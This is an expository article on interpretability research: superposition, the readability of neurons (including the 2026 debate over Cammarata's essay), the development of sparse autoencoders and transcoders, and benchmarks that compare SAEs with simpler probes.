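Sharing causes errors only when both features are present, so its loss depends on $p^2$. If the features are always present, sharing has a loss of 0.33 and storing only one has a loss of 0.08. If each is present 10% of the time, the losses are 0.003 and 0.031, so the loss from sharing is about nine times lower. The losses are equal at $p = 4/7$.

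Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift in networks with 20 features and five dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the five most important ones. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and later in more complicated arrangements. The less important features were the first to share dimensions. A version without the ReLU stored only five features at every level of sparsity.

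### Five features in two dimensions

With five sparse features and two dimensions, the network can arrange the features as the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. If each direction has length 1, a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to each of its neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. A bias of −0.31 cancels the effect on the neighbours. The table shows the totals before the bias and the ReLU, and the network's final output.

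| Feature | Only 1 present: total | Output | 1 and 3 present: total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, the output is too weak but otherwise correct. Longer vectors and a larger negative bias could raise it to 1. When features 1 and 3 are both present, both disappear from the output, and feature 2 appears although it was absent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this kind of mistake with a network that mistakes the combination of "dog" and "heart" for "apple". If each of the five features is present in 5% of inputs, only about 2% of inputs contain two or more, so such mistakes are rare enough to tolerate.

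Large networks have much more room for superposition because a space with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a small network can compute with features in superposition, at least for a simple function such as the absolute value. They suggested that real networks might be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron.

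Earlier interpretability papers had considered superposition, and mathematicians had long studied the closely related problem of compressed sensing. "Toy Models of Superposition" did not claim to have invented the idea. Its contribution was to show unambiguously that superposition can happen in a neural network. The paper said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", since the sparse, independent features were built into the data.

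The paper came from a frontier company, but its experiments needed very little computing power, and Elhage and colleagues published a notebook that let anyone reproduce several of the figures. If neurons mix unrelated features arbitrarily, studying them one at a time is a poor strategy, so the paper led many researchers to separate the features first, using sparse autoencoders.

### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

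In 2023, an OpenAI project started by Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, seemed to confirm that language-model neurons were mostly unreadable. The team gave GPT-4 examples of text along with a neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the team compared the predictions with the real values.

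The neurons came from GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 of them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance in the activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. For activations $a_t$ with mean $\bar a$ and predictions $\hat a_t$, the usual formula for the share of variance captured is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \hat a_t)^2}{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}$$

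An explanation can correctly identify what a neuron responds to and still fail this test. Suppose a neuron that responds to ships has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 on four words. Given the explanation "ships", GPT-4 might predict 0, 6, 0 and 8 because the second word is "harbour". The squared errors add up to 36 and the variation around the mean adds up to 48, so the explanation captures only 25% of the variance.

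A low score could therefore mean that the neuron was polysemantic, that GPT-4 had written a bad explanation, or that a good explanation was too short to predict exact values. The researchers could not easily tell these causes apart.

### A second look at the cat and the car

On October 15, 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay arguing that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. He calls it an informal "working hypothesis". In the most famous example, he argues, cat faces and car fronts excite the same neuron because both contain a V shape.

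The explanation also predicts how the neuron responds to other images. The neuron fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Rounded shapes inhibit it, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These responses are better evidence for the explanation than a common theme noticed in a handful of pictures. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. The revised claim explains why cats and cars share a neuron without reducing it to a detector of Vs.

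Cammarata's argument about another circuit bears more directly on superposition. *Zoom In* had described a car detector whose output seemed to spread into several dog detectors. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons for a later layer to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. If so, the network was not storing anything in it, and the most important published example of superposition in InceptionV1 was a mistake. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

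Cammarata proposes a different cause for most of the remaining polysemanticity, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out from one meaning into related ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the first and last meanings were unrelated. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote, had already suggested this idea, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training.

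A network that runs out of neurons should combine unrelated features if superposition is the main cause, but should learn broader categories if Cammarata is right about recursive generalization. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found broader categories in the smaller ones. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for particular kinds.

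Cammarata also blames InceptionV1's design for much of the confusion. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After he added later improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of them. The results are impressive for vision, but they depend on his own judgement of what counts as interpretable.

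### Why 1.7% and 70% are different measurements

Cammarata then returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. By his estimate, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning, as Hindustan Times reports. It is tempting to conclude that the readable share of the model rose from 1.7% to 70% in three years, but the two figures measure different things:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
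| Neurons | All 307,200 | A random 500 |
| Question | Does a short explanation predict the activations? | Does the neuron have one main meaning? |
| Standard | More than half of the variance captured | A judgement about how closely the meanings are related |

The two results aren't directly comparable because a neuron can pass the 2026 test and fail the 2023 one, like the ship neuron above. The sample is large enough, since 500 neurons give a margin of error of only about four percentage points. A fair comparison would apply the 2023 test to new explanations of the same neurons. The result would probably be higher than 1.7%, because the models that write explanations have improved, but the published figures don't show how much higher.

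A third estimate uses yet another unit. Neurons in Qwen3-32B can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones, and Cammarata counts the two ends, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron that responds to legal documents at one end and recipes at the other counts as two poles with one main job each, although someone counting whole neurons might call it polysemantic.

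The figures also depend on how many weak activations the researcher includes. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic but also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata doesn't think the exact percentage is important and included one because early readers wanted a rough number. When he examined smaller samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

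Even if all these neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes, superposition may still be common elsewhere in a language model. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. If most of them have their own meanings, the stream has to carry far more meanings than it has dimensions, which is what Elhage and colleagues called superposition. They had noted that it can occur in parts of a network without neurons.

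### Nanda and other critics

Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objected that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. One neuron in the essay responds to the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than an expensive alternative. A category that specific may be real, but researchers who accept such categories freely can find one for almost any collection of texts.

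Cammarata's best answer is that closer inspection often reveals a real connection. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the essay at length, quotes the case of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into apparently random letters. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words too. Because this connection was already in the data, it is more convincing than a theme chosen to fit the examples.

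Nanda also doubts that explaining many neurons can guarantee a complete picture, and argues that researchers still have to explain how neurons work together in circuits. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and a correct description of each neuron would not reveal the plan.

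*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because most neurons could have one main meaning even if nobody has yet identified it or worked out how the neurons interact.

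The most excited comments came from outside interpretability research. An OpenAI employee known as roon thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". Dean Ball was also enthusiastic at first, but wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about the discovery but wrong about its meaning. Mowshowitz quotes one observer's complaint that OpenAI staff who did not work on interpretability were hailing the essay as a second coming, while interpretability researchers were calling it "fine".

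### The companion paper

Goodfire published the more technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on November 10. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts, on each token. Since this is a different model from Qwen3-32B, the paper doesn't directly check the 90% figure.

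Tigges and colleagues do replace some of the essay's judgements with experiments. They set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and which later ones used its output, and grouped these circuits by function. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, occasionally had a separate function related to tornadoes. This work partly meets Nanda's demand for circuits. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

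AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would fire. The second model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. This is a fairly easy test, since almost any description that mentions Colorado would separate passages about Colorado from random ones. It would be better to compare passages about Colorado with passages about Utah.

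In a second test, closer to the one from 2023, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations and substituted values that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard with a badly mistaken description.

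The paper has five authors, including Cammarata. They worked outside the frontier labs on an open-weight model, and the agents did much of the slow work of examining neurons, which people had done by hand in 2020. Goodfire's funding surely helped, but the main evidence in both the essay and the companion paper didn't depend on access to a closed model.

### Tests by other researchers

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, soon reached a similar conclusion with a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a password-cracking tool and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled,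 neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so finding neurons with one clear meaning does not show that each fact has its own neuron. They also used individual neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

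How clearly a neuron seems to have a single meaning may depend on the texts that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing Goodfire's descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from its prompt. These tests would be useful because people who want to use interpretability for safety care most about unfamiliar situations.

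inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested Goodfire's result about weak activations on 23 open models. Tigges and colleagues had kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts that the model selected for each token, but they had left alone a shared expert that is always on. Counting that expert too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share it needed to 12%.

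In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts make Nanda's worry about completeness more concrete, since a full account of a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. They don't show that the neurons are polysemantic, because a model can use many neurons that each have one meaning. The same researchers plan to test the 90% figure next by labelling neurons themselves.

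## Sparse autoencoders and who developed them

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few latents, was the standard tool for separating the layer's features before some researchers returned to neurons in 2026. The idea came from neuroscience, and NLP researchers had applied it to words by 2015. In autumn 2023, two teams, one at Anthropic and one outside the frontier labs, showed that SAEs could find readable latents in language models. The teams worked in parallel, but both drew on the same earlier report.

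### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe an SAE with two formulas. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers, one for each latent, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild $x$:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. The biases $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants.

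In an invented example, an activation has three numbers, $x = (2, 3, 4)$, and an SAE has four latents. For simplicity, the biases are zero and the encoder multiplies $x$ by the decoder's directions.

| Latent | Direction | Product with $x$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Legal text | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| Recipes | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Computer code | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |

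The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3, 4), which is $x$. The SAE has broken down three numbers that meant nothing by themselves into some French and a lot of law.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, one for errors in the reconstruction and one that penalises activity:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

In the example, the first term is zero and the second is $7\lambda$. A dictionary made of the three original neurons would also rebuild $x$ perfectly, but its penalty would be $(2+3+4)\lambda = 9\lambda$, so training favours the two latents. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

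With more latents than dimensions, infinitely many combinations can produce the same vector. A decomposition is useful only if few latents are active at once, and even then finding the sparsest combination can take an impractical amount of computation. Bricken and colleagues tried more powerful methods before choosing SAEs. They wanted a method that could handle billions of activations, and they worried that a more powerful one might recover features that the language model can't extract. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so it is less likely to recover such features.

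### Labelling and steering

Training a sparse autoencoder produces latents that are numbered but not labelled. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) labelled them by adapting the method that OpenAI had used on GPT-2's neurons. GPT-4 described each latent from five of the 20 text fragments that activated it most, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, a description about legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so some labels were useless.

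Labels based on the strongest activations can also be too narrow. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens where the latent was strongly active, but 25% of those where it was barely active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by a member of another early SAE team, makes the same point about the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in one of Anthropic's Claude models. The post estimates, by eye from a graph, that the label suits less than 10% of that latent's activations.

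Steering means changing a latent and letting the model continue. To move latent $i$ from $f_i$ to a new value $f'_i$, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activation:

$$x' = x + (f'_i - f_i)\,d_i$$

In the example above, raising the French latent from 2 to 6 gives (6, 3, 4), and switching it off gives (0, 3, 4). Adding only the difference preserves any part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. When Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the Arabic latent at its highest observed value, the model wrote Arabic. This is better evidence than the label alone, because the SAE was trained only on the activations in one layer, without information about their effect on the output.

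### From the visual cortex to transformers

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that when an algorithm learns to describe photographs using few active elements, those elements come to resemble cells in the visual cortex. This approach became known as sparse coding, and learning the elements as dictionary learning. In natural language processing, Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings in 2015, as did Arora and colleagues in 2018. Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder for the same purpose.

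*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to a transformer. Its four authors, including Olshausen, worked at Berkeley, New York University and Facebook's AI research lab. They illustrated the earlier work on words with "apple", which splits into 0.22 of "mobile&IT", 0.16 of "fruit" and smaller or vaguer parts. They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, and one of its items responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". A simple classifier using only that item's activation could tell the verb from other uses of "left" about as well as a version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech (F1 scores of 96.5% and 96.3%, respectively).

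Yun and colleagues described dictionaries that typically have more items than dimensions, though Bricken and colleagues later called the Yun team's dictionary undercomplete, meaning that it had fewer items than dimensions. Yun's team solved a separate optimisation problem for every activation vector rather than using an autoencoder, and presented the results as a way to visualise transformers. Their work came more than a year before *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Anthropic's researchers suggested dictionary learning as one of three ways to deal with superposition.

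Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety startup, took up that suggestion in December 2022. For *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they made artificial activations from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. A simple SAE recovered almost all the original directions, which slightly surprised them. The penalty had to be within a certain range, but the dictionary could be up to eight times larger than necessary.

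Their results on a real language model with 31 million parameters were poor. SAEs of different sizes learned different latents, and Sharkey later suspected that the team had trained the SAEs too little. But the three had published early so that others could build on the method, and two teams did.

### The two papers of autumn 2023

Cunningham and colleagues published their paper on sparse autoencoders in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs on 4 October. Cunningham's team had five members, including Sharkey, who supervised the project. The team's affiliations included the research group EleutherAI, MATS and the nonprofit Apollo Research. Anthropic's paper had 24 authors.

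| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M (6 and 24 layers), both public | A one-layer model trained for the study |
| Where they applied the SAE | Mainly the residual stream | The MLP layer's 512 neurons |
| Activations used for training | 5–50 million | 8 billion |
| Number of latents | 1,024 in the main comparison | 512 to 131,072, with most analysis on 4,096 |
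| Encoder and decoder | Shared weights | Separate weights |
| Latents that stopped activating | Left alone | Reset during training |
| Evaluation | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and a patching test | A human rater, Claude, and steering |

Cunningham and colleagues found that their latents scored higher than individual dimensions, random directions and the results of two older statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers but nearly gone by the last. They also patched latents on a task in which the model chooses between names, to make it behave as if "Vanessa" had replaced "Bob". This required changing fewer latents than components from principal component analysis, one of the older methods.

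Their reconstructions lost a lot of information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which is an increase in loss of $\ln(40/25) \approx 0.47$. In MLP layers, so many latents stopped activating that the team couldn't reliably get more working latents than neurons.

Bricken and colleagues trained on at least 160 times as many activations and had more success with an MLP layer. Co-author Adam Jermyn rated samples of latents and neurons for interpretability out of 14, without knowing which were which. The median was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, meaning that Jermyn could not guess what the typical neuron represented. When the output of the SAE with 4,096 latents replaced the MLP activations, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides. The largest SAE, with 131,072 latents,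 kept 94.5%.

Anthropic's team also ran two controls that the outside team did not. They trained a second language model from a different random starting point and found a latent in it whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic latent. They also shuffled the first model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Most of the latents they could interpret in that SAE responded to a single token, so the richer latents in the original depended on what the model had learned.

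Cunningham and colleagues had evidence from models with several layers. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that a one-layer model might be unusually favourable to the method, and cited outside work on deeper models as reassurance. Cunningham's team also needed little hardware, since one training run took under an hour on a single GPU. Anthropic's larger budget made its evidence much more thorough, but a small team could reach the basic finding without it.

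### Was this independent discovery?

Two groups discover something independently if each has done most of its work before it could learn of the other's result, and if neither takes the essential step from the other or from a common source. Starting from the same problem is compatible with independence, but starting from the same solution is not. The two SAE papers do well on timing, since less than five weeks separated them and both projects must have taken months. They do worse on shared sources:

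- **December 2022:** Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thank Trenton Bricken for comments on the Conjecture report.
- **June 2023:** *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* mentions that Bricken, by then at Anthropic, has also replicated Conjecture's result on artificial data.
- **July 2023:** Cunningham publishes interim results in *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, which already reports that the latents beat every baseline tested.
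- **September 2023:** Cunningham and colleagues thank Anthropic's Adam Jermyn for feedback on earlier versions of their paper.
- **October 2023:** Bricken and colleagues thank four of the five outside authors for comments on theirs.

The two teams describe this history slightly differently. Bricken and colleagues call the outside work a parallel investigation motivated by *Toy Models of Superposition*. They credit the Conjecture researchers with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several approaches. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a member of Cunningham's team, says that both groups followed the Conjecture report, though its author didn't know how directly the report had inspired Anthropic. According to the post, both teams were pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work.

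Both groups took the method from the same report, or at least knew that report well, so they did not discover it independently. Their evidence that it works on language models is more independent, because they used different models, layers, code and amounts of data. Their agreement is therefore valuable as a replication.

A commenter on the comparison called the episode a case of multiple discovery and concluded that no single team was critical to the research. The label is too generous, but Sharkey's later guess that the Conjecture report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months gives some support to the conclusion. If he is right, someone else would soon have tried SAEs. The groups also came to overlap, and by August 2024 Hoagy Cunningham was co-writing research notes at Anthropic.

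### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders

The sparsity penalty makes latents too weak even when the SAE has found the right ones. If one latent has to reproduce the number 2 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(2 - f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1.5$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Rajamanoharan, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addressed this by separating the decision to switch a latent on from the calculation of its strength, and applying the penalty only to the decision. Glen Taggart, working on the same known problem, found a similar method in parallel. Other variants change the activation function after the encoder (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025). TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values, so with $k = 2$ the values 5, 2 and 0.3 become 5, 2 and 0. Makhzani and Frey had used it in autoencoders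 by 2014, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in 2024. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and others at Google DeepMind introduced to SAEs the same year, sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

### Transcoders

An SAE shows which latents are active at one point in a model, but not how an MLP layer computes one set of latents from another. A single latent usually involves many neurons, each with an activation function that bends at zero, so the connection between two latents changes with the input. An experiment showing that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent on one text doesn't establish whether English surnames would do the same.

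Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP layer with a wider one in which few latents are active. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it receives the MLP layer's input and learns to predict its output:

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z_i$ is the activation of its latent $i$. If latent $i$ in one layer writes the direction $d_i$ and latent $j$ in a later layer reads the direction $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

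$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The product in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. If it is 0.4 and latent $i$ has an activation of 3, the contribution is 1.2. A researcher can find a general connection from the weights and then see how much it matters on a particular text.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by trying to work out what latents in GPT-2 small responded to without seeing the texts that activated them. They traced one latent back to a semicolon at the current position, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the latent responded to semicolons between academic citations, and the texts confirmed this. The test is convincing because they had to commit to an answer before checking it.

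They also compared 50 transcoder latents with 50 SAE latents, again without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. That difference is too small to favour either method. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with similar sparsity. But the researchers had chosen the learning rate using transcoders alone, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs. The transcoder method also takes attention patterns as given, so researchers can't use it to explain why a head attends where it does.

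Two of the three authors worked at universities, Jacob Dunefsky at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia, and Yale supplied the computing power. In January 2024, Anthropic had already reported early experiments with transcoders and pointed out that they would make circuits much easier to analyse, though its researchers could not yet tell whether the latents were better than an SAE's. Li and colleagues had also proposed a version called "MLP stretchers". Dunefsky and colleagues credited both groups, and thanked Anthropic's Joshua Batson for a conversation that "inspired us to investigate transcoders in the first place".

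Researchers outside the labs developed transcoders for circuit analysis and compared them carefully with SAEs. Lab teams then used them in larger projects. Google DeepMind included transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, and Anthropic's circuit-tracing work uses a version in which one latent can write to several layers.

### SAEs in 2026

In 2026, a researcher can often download an SAE, run a prompt and look up the most active latents on Neuronpedia. The labels there are hypotheses about what the latents represent, which the researcher can test by steering or removing the latents. Other researchers use latents as the units of a circuit and trace how they affect one another across layers. Google DeepMind's team has moved its basic research away from SAEs. Recent work on single neurons at Goodfire and Anthropic offers an alternative that requires no dictionary.

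## Benchmarks of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs after SAEs did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Until then, most papers had evaluated an SAE by how accurately it rebuilds activations and how few latents it uses at a time, both of which training already optimises. Good scores on both don't show that the latents are the language model's own features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory rebuild everything perfectly with one active latent at a time. It could do this by keeping a separate latent for every activation, like a lookup table, which wouldn't explain anything about the language model.

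Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same problem in practice. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once, and trained SAEs of exactly the right size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, which shows that the task was possible. The other three recovered almost none, although their reconstructions still looked reasonable, so the reconstruction score was a poor indicator of whether an SAE had found the features.

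A fair test needs a task that researchers can score without knowing the model's true features, such as recognising harmful requests. It also needs a simple baseline, because an SAE takes more compute than simpler methods and should do something they can't. Finally, it needs a null model, a version of the experiment with nothing to discover, so that researchers can see how well the method scores even then.

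### Feature absorption and unstable latents

The sparsity penalty causes a known fault in SAEs, in which a latent fails to activate on some inputs that contain its feature. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $n$, and the word "snake" activates both at strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each direction reconstructs $s + n$ perfectly, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. If its "snake" latent points along $(s+n)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, it can reconstruct the same vector alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours an SAE whose "starts with S" latent does not activate on "snake".

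David Chanin and four colleagues described this problem, known as feature absorption, in 2024. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a "starts with S" latent might fire on 95% of the words it should and miss an arbitrary 5%. Someone who looked only at the words that activate it would label it "starts with S" and not notice the exceptions. Missing them would be harmless for spelling, but serious in a latent meant to detect deception.

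SAEs are also unstable. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features (reported in Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). Bricken and colleagues had found a close match for their Arabic latent in a second language model, but one conspicuous latent is weak evidence about thousands of others. If a model has far more features than an SAE has latents, two SAEs could each learn a different selection of real features, so the low overlap doesn't prove that the unshared latents are false. But in that case, no single SAE can capture all of the model's features.

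### Detecting known concepts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as determining whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Three of the five authors were at MIT, and the other two, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were on the Google DeepMind team whose Gemma Scope SAEs the study used.

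To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni's group picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on only those. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. They expected SAEs to help most when labelled data was scarce or poor, because a classifier using a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn spurious patterns than one using thousands of raw activations.

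Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result makes SAEs look better than they are. To avoid this, the group imitated a practitioner choosing a tool. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison using randomly flipped labels, they did no better than logistic regression, one of the standard classifiers.

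Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder latents often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase. They could not have predicted this from the latent's label, "mentions of living rooms".

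In October 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, and their baseline used the highest value of each raw dimension. This made the baseline weak, because a raw dimension usually means little by itself. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use the whole text but gave the baselines only the last token, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learned which tokens to use. The MIT-led group wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that its results were now "substantially more negative" than in an earlier post.

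### Steering and two replies

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering. All but one of the eight authors were at Stanford, and Atticus Geiger was at the Pr(AI)²R Group. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models and had a language model write examples with and without each concept. One baseline, difference-in-means, simply subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it:

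$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

They steered the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to its activations. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean, $3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)$. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a model gets no credit for mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence if it ignores the question.

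| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
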